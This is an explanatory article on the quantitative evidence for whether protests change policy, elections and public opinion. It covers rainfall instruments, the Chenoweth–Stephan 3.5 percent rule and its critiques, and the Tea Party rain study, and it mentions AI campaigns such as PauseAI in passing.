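# Does protest change policy, elections and public opinion? The quantitative evidence and its bearing on AI campaigns

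## What it takes to show that a protest changed anything

Protest is collective public action, such as a march, rally, strike or sit-in, through which people press a demand outside elections and lobbying. Historians credit protest movements with contributing to major changes, including women's suffrage and the end of legal segregation in the United States. Attempts to measure such effects came late, and Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, knew of almost no earlier work that estimated how protest affects later politics. Economists and political scientists have since built a modest literature from cross-country counts of campaigns, county election returns, opinion polls and experiments. Newer campaigns such as PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, also hold protests, and most of the evidence about their chances comes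 from protests for other causes.

The main difficulty is that people protest where and when opinion is already moving. Suppose a county holds a large rally against a tax in spring and votes heavily for the anti-tax party in autumn. The rally may have won votes, or the county may have turned against the tax over the winter, with that shift leading to both the rally and the vote. Researchers call it reverse causation when a change in opinion brings out the protesters, and confounding when an outside event, such as a factory closure, affects both the protest and the vote.

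Protesters also differ from other people. *Protests* (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2024), a review of the economics literature, finds in survey data from many countries that interest in politics, a high regard for liberty and democracy, and talking about politics with friends all predict who takes part. A place with many such people would differ politically from its neighbours even if nobody there ever marched. Statistical adjustment for income, race or past votes can't remove differences that nobody has measured, such as a recent rise in anger in one county. The bias can also understate the effect of protest. When people march because they are losing, a raw comparison makes protest look useless or even harmful.

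### Which outcome, and how much protest

A protest can change public opinion (what people tell pollsters), votes in elections, or policy (what legislatures and officials do), and any of these can change without the others. A representative who fears a crowd may change her position even though her constituents' views have not changed, and her new position may not affect the law if the bill was going to pass anyway.

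Within public opinion, salience (how prominent an issue is in public attention, whichever side people take) differs from support. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) tracked 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022. Tweets and Google searches on the protesters' issue jumped and fell back to their old level within two weeks, while views on policy mostly stayed the same. Anyone who looked only at the searches would have called nearly all of these movements successes. The revised paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), also examines election results and the policies that politicians propose and adopt.

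A protest can raise a party's vote share by bringing out more of its supporters or by persuading other voters to switch. In a town where 250 people vote for party A and 250 for party B, a rally that brings ten more supporters of A to the polls raises A's share to 260 out of 510, or 51.0 percent. A rally that instead wins over five of B's voters raises A's share to 255 out of 500, which is also 51.0 percent. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by counting each party's votes as a percentage of all residents, because persuasion lowers B's percentage while extra turnout for A leaves it unchanged.

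Three questions about the cause are also easily confused: whether the American civil rights movement mattered, whether one particular day of marches mattered, and what one more marcher would have added that day. Each needs a different comparison. The movement should be compared with a history without those years of organising, the day with the same movement without that day's marches, and the extra marcher with a slightly smaller crowd. A movement could have a very large effect even if one more marcher on a given day had almost none. Cantoni and colleagues make a related distinction between theoretical models of one-off protests, which deal with how people manage to coordinate at all, and models of movements, which deal with how protest persists, spreads and changes its membership.

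### Comparing places and comparing times

Cross-national comparison has the widest scope. A researcher lists campaigns around the world, records each one's size, methods and outcome, and looks for features that the successful ones share. The Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) data cover 622 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. All of them are maximalist, meaning they aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, rather than win a policy reform. No other design covers whole movements from beginning to end. Its weakness is that countries differ in many ways at once. For example, a government close to collapse may attract an enormous crowd, but it might have fallen without one.

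In matching, researchers pair each place that had a protest with places that had none but were similar in population, income, past votes and other traits, then compare what happened next. This removes differences in the traits used for matching. But two counties with identical census figures can still differ in how many residents were ready to get angry, so matching by itself does little about reverse causation.

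Panel models follow the same counties through several elections. They give each county its own baseline, known as a fixed effect, which removes everything that stays constant there, such as its religious make-up or long-standing support for one party. A similar baseline for each year removes shocks that hit the whole country, leaving only change within a county over time. Cantoni and colleagues, who use the same technique with countries, point out that characteristics that change slowly leave too little variation to learn from. A worse problem for studying protest arises if a county's opinion shifts between two elections and that shift causes the protests. The fixed effect doesn't remove the shift, because it removes only what stays constant.

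Difference-in-differences, a related method, compares the change over time in places with protest to the change in places without it. If support for a law rises from 40 to 46 percent in counties with marches and from 40 to 44 percent in the rest, the estimated effect is 6 minus 4, or 2 percentage points. The estimate is right only if support would have changed by the same amount in both groups had nobody marched. Frequent polls from before the protest allow a partial check, since support in the two groups should already have been moving in parallel. Gethin and Pons note that most earlier studies compare just two periods, which makes this check impossible.

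The method subtracts the 4 points that both groups share, which is correct if they came from a general drift in opinion. But people in every county watched the marches on television, and if that caused the shared change, the estimate leaves out two thirds of the marches' effect.

For that reason, Gethin and Pons also run national event studies, which track the whole country just before and just after a movement breaks out. These studies can pick up effects that spread through national media, but they also pick up the effects of other events around the same time. American views on race shifted after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, but the killing and its news coverage could have shifted them without any protest. One of Gethin and Pons's remedies is to look separately at six movements that no particular event had immediately triggered. The two designs tend to miss different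 things, so a null result in both is much more convincing than a null result in either one alone.

### Using the weather as a coin toss

In a natural experiment, chance rather than the researcher decides which places experience something. In research on protest, the chance event is usually rain, which keeps people at home and doesn't depend on the opinions of a county's residents. Researchers can therefore use rain as an instrumental variable, which is something close to random that changes the size of a protest, to estimate the protest's effect.

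The calculation has two ingredients. The first stage is the effect of rain on attendance. The reduced form is the effect of rain on the final outcome, such as votes. With a single instrument, as Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, set out, the estimate is simply a ratio:

effect of protest = reduced form ÷ first stage

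An invented example shows it at work. Take counties that all have the same usual chance of rain on the date of a rally. In the dry ones, 1.0 percent of residents attend and the protesters' party later wins 50 percent of the vote. In the wet ones, 0.8 percent attend and the party wins 49 percent. Rain cut attendance by 0.2 points and vote share by 1 point, so:

(49 − 50) ÷ (0.8 − 1.0) = (−1) ÷ (−0.2) = 5

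Each additional percentage point of residents at the rally raises the party's vote share by 5 points. This estimate comes from comparing bigger rallies with smaller ones. Multiplying 5 by the percentage of residents who attended, to get the effect of holding the rally at all, therefore assumes that every protester adds the same amount. The estimate also leaves out any effect of national news coverage if that coverage reached wet and dry counties alike.

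The ratio measures a causal effect only if rain reduces attendance and is unrelated to local politics. The example holds the usual chance of rain fixed because rainy and dry regions vote differently for many reasons. The most demanding condition is the exclusion restriction, the assumption that rain affects the vote only through the protest and, where the researcher measures protest by headcount, only through the headcount. Madestam and colleagues, who applied the method to the Tea Party rallies of 2009, name two ways this assumption could fail. Rain may make the rally unpleasant, so that those who attend leave less motivated, and it may keep journalists away. Suppose that half of the one-point loss in the example came from missing press coverage. The effect of attendance would then be 2.5, not 5. The reduced form would still show that good weather for the rally helped the party, but the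 estimated effect per protester would be too large.

A small first stage greatly magnifies such errors, along with ordinary sampling noise, because the estimate is calculated by dividing by the first stage. If rain had cut attendance by only 0.05 points, the same half-point effect through the press would add 10 to the estimate instead of 2.5.

This is a common problem. Lal and colleagues re-ran 70 instrumental-variable designs from 67 political science articles, and in 68 of them the instrumental estimate was larger than the one from a plain regression. In 24 it was at least five times larger. That is odd, because researchers usually use instruments in the belief that plain regression exaggerates effects. In the observational studies the gap was widest where the first stage was weakest, but this pattern nearly disappeared in studies with randomised instruments. Lal and colleagues therefore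 suspect that some instruments affected the outcome by other routes, and that a weak first stage magnified the resulting bias. Larger estimates can also have innocent explanations. Crowd counts are inaccurate, and the errors can bias a plain regression towards zero. Rain also reveals the effect of protest only where attendance depends on the weather, and Madestam and colleagues suggest that moderates who skip a wet rally might be unusually good at influencing others. A large estimate therefore doesn't prove a mistake, but it deserves little trust without a strong first stage.

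Rain falls on whole regions. Neighbouring counties get wet together and also tend to vote alike (spatial correlation), so several hundred wet counties may amount to a handful of separate weather systems, and a single storm could pass over places that were drifting left anyway. To check for this, researchers run a placebo test, which repeats the analysis with rain from days when nobody protested. If rain on some April day in 1994 "predicts" the 2010 election as well as rain on the day of the rally does, the original finding is probably an accident of geography. Madestam and colleagues tried 627 such dates. A placebo test guards well against coincidence, but it can't detect whether rain affected the result by keeping journalists away from the rally, because there was no rally to cover on the placebo days.

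Survey experiments randomly assign people to see different accounts of a protest, so researchers do not need the weather to supply random variation. Prior opinion cannot explain the difference between the groups, and reverse causation is impossible. For *Demonstrating Power*, researchers showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration and varied four features of the event between versions. The result does not show whether the reaction lasts, whether it persists alongside an ordinary week's other news, or whether a politician who reports a change of mind goes on to vote differently.

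### How a protest could work

The account of protest that economists know best is that it gives politicians information. A politician does not know how much voters care about an issue, and marching is uncomfortable and takes time, so a crowd is evidence that they do care. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann 1993) describes a leader who takes a cue from the size of the movement. The cue is imperfect because some extremists protest whatever they privately know and many other people stay at home. The leader learns from turnout that differs from what she expected, so a mayor who expected ten thousand marchers learns little when ten thousand come. *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action* extends the idea to elections, in which voters look at the number of activists before deciding whether to vote out the incumbent.

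On this account, a protest can change policy by revealing what people already think, without changing anyone's preferences. People often mistake this for having no effect. Researchers can test the account using rainfall. A politician who knows it rained should allow for that when she judges the crowd, so wet and dry districts should end up with the same policy. Even if rain kept her from learning what people thought, she would learn it from later polls and elections, and any difference in policy should shrink. Madestam and colleagues found no such shrinkage after the Tea Party rallies, which is evidence against information being the whole explanation.

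Protests can also have an effect through media coverage, which reaches people who were nowhere near them. Coverage can raise the salience of an issue and, depending on what it shows, produce sympathy or alarm. Much of this happens nationally, and national effects are the hardest to detect by comparing counties.

Recruitment works more slowly. Strangers meet at a rally, swap numbers, start a local group and spend the next year knocking on doors. Candidates also have reason to court an organised group with volunteers and money. Taking part may itself become a habit. Cantoni and colleagues cite a Hong Kong study by Bursztyn and colleagues (2021), in which joining a protest in 2017 made a person 46.7 percent more likely to join the next one a year later. Habit alone cannot produce more new votes than there were protesters, so any larger effect requires protesters to win over or mobilise people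 who did not attend.

Disruption can work without changing anyone's mind. A strike or blockade harms an employer or government every day it continues, and the target may give in once conceding is less harmful than holding out. The public may resent the disruption, so an opinion poll could show a campaign losing support just as it gets what it asked for.

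## The 3.5 percent figure and the comparison of nonviolent and violent campaigns

The 3.5 percent figure, the best-known number in research on protest, comes from the NAVCO data on maximalist campaigns. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, two American political scientists, spent two years collecting such campaigns from around the world and comparing the armed ones with the unarmed. Chenoweth had studied terrorism and civil war and, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), initially suspected that only violence had achieved major political change. But their 2008 article, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reported that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, against 26 percent of violent ones. They published a book with the same title in 2011, and Chenoweth announced the 3.5 percent figure in 2013.

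### What went into the count

The 323 campaigns in the article, all from 1900 to 2006, formed the first version of the NAVCO data. Stephan and Chenoweth defined a campaign as a series of continuous, observable tactics in pursuit of a political objective, usually with recognisable leaders and often with a name, which excludes spontaneous riots. Campaigns also had to be maximalist, so they left out major social and economic movements, including the American civil rights movement, although they included about ten campaigns that fit none of their categories. Chenoweth (2013), in *Civil Resistance and the “3.5% Rule”*, adds a minimum of a thousand observed participants.

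Stephan and Chenoweth took their list of violent campaigns mainly from the Correlates of War project, a long-running database of conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. No such database existed for nonviolent campaigns, so they searched the literature on nonviolent conflict, checked each case against encyclopedias and case studies, and then asked experts which notable campaigns they had missed.

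Stephan and Chenoweth labeled each campaign either nonviolent, if it was "primarily or entirely" so, or violent, if its members committed a significant amount of violence. They concede that this is a simplification. The African National Congress in South Africa used both methods at different times, and in many countries armed and unarmed groups fought the same government side by side.

In the article, a campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of its end and the coders judged that it had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won substantial concessions short of its goal, such as limited autonomy for a region that wanted independence, counted as a limited success. Campaigns still under way in 2006 counted as failures. The book used a stricter rule, which the activist resource site Commons Library quotes as full achievement of the goals within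 a year of the campaign's peak. A campaign that brought down a government eighteen months after its largest march could therefore be a success in the article and a failure in the book.

Under both rules, a campaign counts as a success only if someone has judged that it mattered. The 53 percent figure therefore partly reflects the causal judgements of historians and coders, and can't be used as independent evidence that those judgements were right. This is less of a problem for the comparison with violent campaigns, because the coders applied the same rule to both kinds of campaign.

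### Numbers, defections and legitimacy

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the greater success of nonviolent campaigns mainly to higher participation. Almost anyone can join a strike or a boycott, whereas fighting takes fitness, secrecy and a willingness to kill. In a 2013 talk, quoted by the blog Necessary Facts (2015), Chenoweth said that nonviolent campaigns were on average four times larger than violent ones. Part of that gap comes from how Chenoweth and Stephan measured size. According to Commons Library, peak participation usually means the largest demonstration for an unarmed campaign and the maximum number of fighters for an armed one. This measure includes people who spend an afternoon at a rally but excludes villagers who feed and hide guerrillas for years.

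Another part of the argument is that nonviolence encourages defections. A soldier who would shoot back at a rebel may refuse to fire on a crowd that contains his neighbours, and a government cannot survive if nobody carries out its orders. In the 2008 article, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown. But when Stephan and Chenoweth tested whether nonviolence made defections more likely, they found no significant effect. Among successful campaigns, security forces had defected in 52 percent of the nonviolent ones and 32 percent of the violent ones, but this comparison leaves out every failed campaign. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that their measure was too narrow, because civil servants sometimes switch sides when the army does not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

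The last part is legitimacy. When a government beats or shoots unarmed people, its own supporters may recoil and foreign governments may turn against it, an effect known as backfire. Where governments responded with violence, Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. The method behind that number normally compares odds, which exaggerate differences if read as probabilities. The overall success rates of 53 and 26 percent have a ratio of about two, but the ratio of their odds is already about three.

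The data don't show that repression backfires, in the sense of helping the campaign it targets. Stephan and Chenoweth found that repression had no significant effect on the outcome of nonviolent campaigns. In one of the fullest models in the 2011 book, which pools nonviolent and violent campaigns, violent repression was associated with much lower odds of success. So unarmed campaigns seem to withstand a crackdown better than armed ones do. International sanctions made no difference, but campaigns with open support from a foreign state did better.

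### How well the advantage holds up

For the book, Chenoweth and Stephan ran eight regressions, statistical models that compare campaigns while holding other recorded differences constant. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-ran them with the original data and code and reproduced the estimates. In three of the eight, however, nonviolence by itself had no statistically significant effect, so chance could easily have produced a gap of that size. The book's table marks those three estimates with asterisks as highly significant, but according to a footnote, the asterisks there refer to a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants.

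Dworschak then focused on the most comprehensive model that still showed a significant effect. It covers only 134 of the 323 campaigns, because the rest lack data on at least one of the traits the model adjusts for.

| Campaigns in the model | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 61 | 23 | 27 percent |
| Nonviolent | 21 | 29 | 58 percent |

After adjustment for population, repression, number of participants and other traits, nonviolent campaigns had about 2.6 times the odds of success of violent ones. The estimate was imprecise, and it was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. When Dworschak added simulated failures modelled on real ones, one extra failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough that the result was no longer significant even at that level.

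This is less serious than it sounds, because a small change can move an estimate from just inside a threshold to outside it. When Dworschak redrew the sample at random 10,000 times, nonviolent campaigns kept an advantage in 93 percent of the draws. That falls short of the usual standard of proof but still suggests a difference.

The result also depends on what the model holds constant. If nonviolence helps mainly because it attracts more people, then comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns of equal size removes most of its benefit. When Dworschak took size out, the estimated advantage grew to about five times the odds of success. Most of the simulated results then lost significance only after more than 17 additional failures, or more than seven in a model that also adjusts for continent and decade. But leaving size out overstates the benefit, because a movement that already has mass support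 can do without weapons, and its popularity would help it win whatever methods it used. Dworschak calculated that an unmeasured difference between campaigns, about as influential as their goals, could make the advantage statistically insignificant again.

The data almost certainly leave out some failed nonviolent campaigns. Encyclopedias rarely record a peaceful movement that the police break up in its second week, but they do record a failed insurgency with thousands of dead. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. Dworschak points out that one main source for the nonviolent list was a study of transitions from autocracy to democracy, which are successes almost by definition, and that another was a bibliography of English-language material in British libraries.

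Fabrice Lehoucq, a political scientist whose work Dworschak summarises, found 13 South American campaigns that he thought the data should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the data had missed some cases but replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for which campaigns to include.

If all eleven go into the table above, the nonviolent success rate drops from 58 to 52 percent. Lowering it to the violent rate of 27 percent would take about 56 unrecorded failures, on top of the 21 recorded ones. That many may exist, but researchers would have to identify them. The violent list also has gaps. The critic Alexei Anisin, whom Dworschak quotes, says that it omits many successful violent revolutions, and the rule of 1,000 battle deaths does exclude armed revolts that win or lose quickly.

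Anisin also objects that "nonviolent" campaigns often involve sticks, stones and burning cars. The coding allows for this, since a campaign only had to be primarily nonviolent. Commons Library reports Chenoweth's later finding that organised armed violence appears to reduce an otherwise peaceful movement's chances, while unarmed collective violence has more ambiguous effects. The 53 and 26 percent success rates therefore compare mass movements, some of which included riots, with insurgencies. They can't be used to work out how a few smashed windows at a march would affect its cause. The evidence on American protest in the 1960s is more useful for that.

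The advantage of nonviolence may also vary widely between groups of protesters. Manekin and Mitts, in *Effective for Whom?* (2022), found a weaker link between nonviolence and success for campaigns by ethnic minorities. In their survey experiments in the United States and Israel, respondents judged the same nonviolent protest as more violent when members of a minority took part. If bystanders see a peaceful protest as violent, the argument from legitimacy fails, because it assumes they recognize the protest as peaceful. Dworschak cites this paper among several studies of settings in which nonviolent tactics may have no advantage.

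The hardest problem is that campaigns did not choose their methods at random. People often take up arms where peaceful protest looks hopeless, because the regime shoots demonstrators or because most of the population is against them, and such people would probably have lost anyway. In the book, Chenoweth and Stephan tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, including the country's level of democracy and an index of its material power. Both could easily affect whether a government survives, whatever methods its opponents use, so they probably violate the exclusion restriction, as Dworschak notes. The evidence is fairly solid that unarmed mass campaigns in the twentieth century won more often than insurgencies did, but much weaker that switching from armed to unarmed methods would have doubled a campaign's chances.

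### How 3.5 percent became a rule

The political scientist Mark Lichbach argued in *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995) that a government could not survive if 5 percent of its population mobilised against it. Chenoweth checked this claim against the NAVCO data and concluded that the threshold might be lower. In a 2013 talk in Boulder, Colorado, Chenoweth said that no campaign had failed after achieving the "active and sustained participation" of 3.5 percent of the population, and that every campaign above that threshold was nonviolent.

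The claim had more than one form even in its first year. According to the event's programme, TEDxBoulder's *Erica Chenoweth* (2013), no government had withstood a challenge of that size "without accommodating the movement or (in extreme cases) disintegrating". The book's criterion for success was the full achievement of a campaign's goals, and accommodation falls well short of that. The talk referred to sustained participation, but the underlying number is attendance at a single peak event, which doesn't measure whether people kept participating.

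The 3.5 percent rule spread in its strongest versions. Robson wrote in the BBC Future article *The '3.5% rule'* (2019) that protests engaging 3.5 percent of the population "have never failed to bring about change". After Donald Trump's return to the presidency, the figure appeared on Reddit, in podcasts and on activist websites, and an organiser told Harvard Magazine (*The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, 2025) that it had become "kind of a golden rule". The 50501 movement, which coordinated protests against Trump in April 2025, announced that once 3.5 percent of people take part in sustained peaceful resistance, "transformative change is inevitable". Campaigners on AI have also cited the figure.

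The 3.5 percent rule is that nearly all campaigns that mobilise at least that share of the population succeed. It does not imply that most successful campaigns were that large, and most were not. The Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth teaches, reverses the rule on one of its pages, which says that most successful movements have mobilised at least 3.5 percent. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, mentions "more than 300 instances" of transformative change with 3.5 percent participation or less. It seems to have misread the 323 campaigns in the original data, a total that includes all the violent campaigns and all the failures.

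### What a near-perfect record can establish

Very few campaigns get 3.5 percent of a country's population onto the streets, so even an unbroken run of successes would rest on a small number of cases. Suppose 20 campaigns had reached that threshold and all had won. If the true failure rate above the threshold were 14 percent, the chance of 20 wins in a row would be 0.86 to the 20th power, or about 5 percent. A perfect record in 20 cases is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 14 percent. With only ten cases, the limit would be 26 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take 59 successes without a failure.

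Those limits are too generous because they depend on the threshold having been fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes. Chenoweth started from Lichbach's 5 percent and then lowered it to fit the data. In any list of campaigns, every campaign above a threshold set just higher than the largest failure will have succeeded. Testing the threshold therefore requires campaigns that were not on the list.

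The calculation also treats the campaigns as independent trials. The Velvet Revolution in Czechoslovakia, the Singing Revolution in the Baltic states and the fall of communism in Albania are all usually credited with passing 3.5 percent, and all took place within a few years of one another while Soviet power was collapsing. Moscow's unwillingness or inability to intervene helped all three, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated successes would be.

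Chenoweth has since revised the claim and now describes the rule as a tendency. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth 2024, first issued in April 2020) calls the figure a descriptive statistic about past movements and not necessarily a prescription for new ones. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5 percent, and at least one movement failed despite exceeding it. The uprising in Bahrain, from 2011 to 2014, drew more than 6 percent of the population at its peak.

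The Center for American Progress lists a second exception, Brunei in 1962. That revolt was an armed rising, which British forces put down, though some writers present it as another nonviolent failure. Chenoweth's summary may count only one nonviolent exception because the Brunei revolt was armed. If Brunei did pass 3.5 percent with an armed campaign, it contradicts the other half of the 2013 claim, that every campaign above that threshold was nonviolent. With two failures in the invented set of 20 campaigns, the observed failure rate would be 10 percent, and the true rate could be as high as 28 percent.

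Chenoweth replies that Brunei and Bahrain were both small monarchies with powerful protectors, Britain and Saudi Arabia respectively. This makes sense, because a ruler who can call in foreign troops doesn't depend on the loyalty of his own, so the argument about defections doesn't apply to him. But the explanation was found after the failure. An earlier one, which the blog post *The three point five percent rule* reproduces from Robson's article, was that Bahrain's protesters had split into competing factions. Both may be right, but then the rule needs at least two further conditions (no outside rescuer and no serious split), and there are too few cases to tell how many more it needs.

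The New European's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* calls Hong Kong a spectacular counterexample, since two million of its roughly seven million people joined the pro-democracy protests and the authorities prevailed. Whether Hong Kong belongs in the comparison depends on what the marchers wanted. The 2019 protests began against a bill to allow extradition to mainland China, and the government withdrew the bill. A defender of the rule can therefore classify them as a policy campaign that won its original demand and falls outside the data, but they count as a failure if coded as a maximalist campaign for democratic self-government. Because the list of cases is so short, the rule depends heavily on such coding decisions.

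Some of the successes are open to similar doubt. The Egyptian protests of 2012 and 2013 are credited with passing the 3.5 percent threshold, but they ended when the army removed an elected president and took power. The coding rules count them as a success because the government they opposed fell.

A failure rate estimated from the last century may not apply to this one. Commons Library reports that both violent and nonviolent revolutionary movements have succeeded less often in recent years, which Chenoweth attributes to governments adapting. A table in the *Journal of Democracy* article *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* shows that 91 of 199 nonviolent campaigns from 1990 to 2020 succeeded, or 46 percent. The original 53 percent covers a different but overlapping period, so the comparison is rough. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) also found that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions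 to democracy has changed over time.

PBS (2023) raises the related problem that social media have made it much easier to assemble 3.5 percent of a population than it was 50 or 100 years ago. If governments were frightened by the years of organising that such a crowd once took, a crowd of the same size should frighten them less today.

### Whether the crowd brings down the government

Even a perfect record in a large sample wouldn't rule out that the governments were already falling when the crowds formed. People who have hated a dictator for years stay at home while the police are loyal, and come out once the police stop shooting. The opening example in Robson's article, the Philippines in 1986, fits this account well. Millions filled the streets of Manila, and the Marcos regime fell on the fourth day. But the defence minister and a senior general had already broken with Marcos, and the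 crowds came partly to shield them from his troops. The crowd surely mattered, because the rebel officers might not have survived without it. But anyone who looked only at its size would credit it with the effect of a split that came first.

Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only once, in its peak year, so their data can't establish the order of events. They acknowledge that leaving out the time dimension allows only tentative causal claims. Where membership figures were missing, they used the year the campaign ended as its peak, which for a successful campaign is the year it won.

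Chenoweth gives reasons to think that size has some effect of its own. A very large protest disrupts the economy, signals wider sympathy, and can convince officials that the movement has reached critical mass, so that they change sides while it is still safe. These reasons are plausible, and they imply that a crowd's effect should rise gradually with its size, without a jump at 3.5 percent.

Large campaigns tend to have other strengths too, and Chenoweth thinks that momentum, organisation, strategic leadership and staying power are probably as important as size. These often come before a turnout of 3.5 percent and help to produce it. In the *Journal of Democracy* table, 56 of 100 campaigns with extensive front-line participation by young people succeeded, compared with 35 of the 99 others. Young people might make a campaign more likely to succeed, or they might join campaigns that already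 look likely to win.

If 3.5 percent turned out in the past because organisers had spent years building unions, church networks and local committees, then a group that gets the same number to a single rally through a viral post lacks that organisation and may not have the same success. Chenoweth warns that the movements in the data did not know about the threshold, and that nobody knows whether it will hold for people who set out to reach it.

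### From overthrowing governments to changing policy

Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement founded in Britain, set out to draw 3.5 percent of the population into sustained protest, arguing that this would guarantee success. Matthews (2020), a member of the movement, describes this argument in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* and objects that the research concerned campaigns against autocratic regimes and occupying armies, while Extinction Rebellion wants new policies from liberal democracies.

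The objection combines a point about goals with a weaker one about political systems. Success is much harder to code for a reform movement than for a campaign to bring down a government. A dictator either leaves or stays, but a climate law can meet half of a campaign's demands, or all of them ten years late. For this reason, as PBS notes, Chenoweth and Stephan did not study causes such as civil rights, women's suffrage or cruelty to animals. Their data therefore contain no success rate for reform campaigns at any level of participation. Chenoweth agrees that the findings may not apply to movements with other kinds of goals.

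The evidence is mixed on whether nonviolent campaigns do better against more democratic governments. Stephan and Chenoweth claimed in 2008 that nonviolent resistance could challenge both democratic and undemocratic opponents, and in one of their models campaigns against more democratic governments did somewhat better. In the fullest models in their book, the government's level of democracy made no clear difference. But a large protest could affect the two kinds of government in very different ways. Under a dictatorship people hide their opinions, so a huge march reveals opposition that nobody could measure before, and it forces soldiers to decide whether to shoot. An elected government can already see how much opposition it faces from polls, and nobody expects its army to fire on marchers. It also has to consider the votes of people who don't march, who are still 96.5 percent of the population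 when 3.5 percent take part.

We can't use the 3.5 percent figure to estimate how many people a reform campaign needs. A government loses far less by accepting a new regulation than by giving up power, so a much smaller crowd might be enough. But if most voters oppose the demand, a crowd of any size might fail.

In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is 12 million people, according to the Center for American Progress. On 14 June 2025, opponents of President Trump held "No Kings" rallies across the country. Data journalists pooled local counts from the public and estimated total attendance at 4 to 6 million, or 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the population. For the next round, on 18 October, press reports gave the organisers' figure of nearly 7 million, or about 2 percent. If that figure is right, 18 October was one of the largest days of protest in American history, but turnout would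 have had to be about 70 percent higher to reach 3.5 percent.

The June estimate also shows how hard it is to tell whether a campaign passed 3.5 percent. Its upper end is 50 percent higher than its lower end, even though the count took place in a rich country with a free press, cameras everywhere and volunteers who wanted to get the number right. Counts from Albania in 1991 or Brunei in 1962 are unlikely to be more accurate. With errors of that size, a campaign recorded at 3 or 4 percent may really have been on the other side of the threshold.

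An American crowd of 12 million would also differ from most of those in the data. The "No Kings" protesters gathered on Saturdays, in many towns at once, and went home in the evening. The crowds that Chenoweth and Stephan studied often belonged to campaigns that also used strikes and boycotts, and they aimed to make the country ungovernable until its rulers left. It isn't clear that "No Kings" would qualify for the data, since a campaign must seek to remove the national leadership, and many protesters may have wanted only to restrain a president whose term ends in January 2029.

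## Rain on the Tea Party rallies of 2009

The Tea Party was the kind of reform movement that the NAVCO data leave out. Its supporters sought lower taxes and a smaller federal government through elections and Congress. Rain fell in only some counties on its first national day of protest, which gave researchers a natural experiment that no list of campaigns can provide.

The movement grew out of anger at government spending after the 2008 financial crisis. In February 2009 Rick Santelli, an editor at the business channel CNBC, attacked a federal plan to refinance mortgages and called on air for a "Chicago Tea Party", a reference to the Boston tax protest of 1773. A few small protests followed, and activists then organised more than 500 rallies for Tax Day, 15 April, when income tax returns are due. They couldn't move the date to avoid bad weather, so Madestam and colleagues could treat rain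 that day as random.

The attendance figures come from the Tea Party's own reports, a tally by the journalist Nate Silver, and one by a think tank in Kansas City. Averaging the three gives about 440,000 protesters nationwide, while adding up the highest count for each county gives about 810,000. The estimated effect of each protester depends on which total is used.

### Wet and dry counties

On Tax Day, 588 counties had at least 0.1 inch of rain, and the other 2,170 had less. Historically, the chance of that much rain on an April day was 25 percent in the wet counties and 20 percent in the dry ones. To account for this difference, Madestam and colleagues sorted the counties into ten groups by their historical chance of rain and in effect compared wet and dry counties within each group. They also adjusted for region, population, income, unemployment, race, immigration and the results of the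 two previous elections. These adjustments leave a comparison between counties that differed in Tax Day rain by chance.

If rain fell on the rallies by chance, it should be unrelated to the results of earlier elections. In 2008 the Republican share of the House vote was 0.99 percentage points higher in the counties that later got wet than in comparable dry ones, with a standard error of 1.32. (A standard error measures the noise in an estimate, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of it.) Chance could easily produce a gap this large. The gap also could not explain the main results, because it favored Republicans in the wet counties, where they did worse after the rallies. Rain also did not predict Barack Obama's share of the 2008 presidential vote or how conservatively members of Congress had voted in earlier years.

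Rain cut attendance by 0.082 percent of residents (standard error 0.021), compared with an average of 0.161 percent. In a county of 100,000 people, that means about 80 fewer protesters where 160 would be typical. The drop is about four times its standard error, so the first stage is reasonably strong. With the highest attendance counts, the drop is 0.170 percent of residents (standard error 0.046), or 58 percent of the average. Madestam and colleagues also estimated the effect on the logarithm of attendance, using only counties with a reported rally. They describe the result as a fall of about 50 percent too, but 0.473 log points is a fall of 38 percent. The smaller figure makes sense because this calculation leaves out rallies that the rain cancelled altogether.

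The table shows how much higher each measure was in dry counties and congressional districts than in comparable wet ones, on the day of the rallies and over the next year and a half.

| Outcome | Advantage of dry places | Standard error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents at the 2009 rally | 0.082 points | 0.021 | 0.161 percent |
| Residents listed online as organisers, 2010 | 0.0077 points | 0.0030 | 0.058 percent |
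| Residents at the 2010 rally | 0.065 points | 0.027 | 0.070 percent |
| Donations per resident, 2009–10 | 0.14 cents | 0.05 cents | 1.0 cent |
| Strong supporters of the Tea Party, October 2010 | 5.7 points | 2.5 | 12.0 percent |
| Residents voting Republican, November 2010 | 1.04 points | 0.30 | 15.0 percent |
| Residents voting Democratic, November 2010 | 0.14 points | 0.35 | 12.8 percent |
| Republican share of votes cast | 1.55 points | 0.69 | 52.5 percent |
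| Conservative score of House member, 2009 | 1.9 points of 100 | 0.9 | 41.1 |
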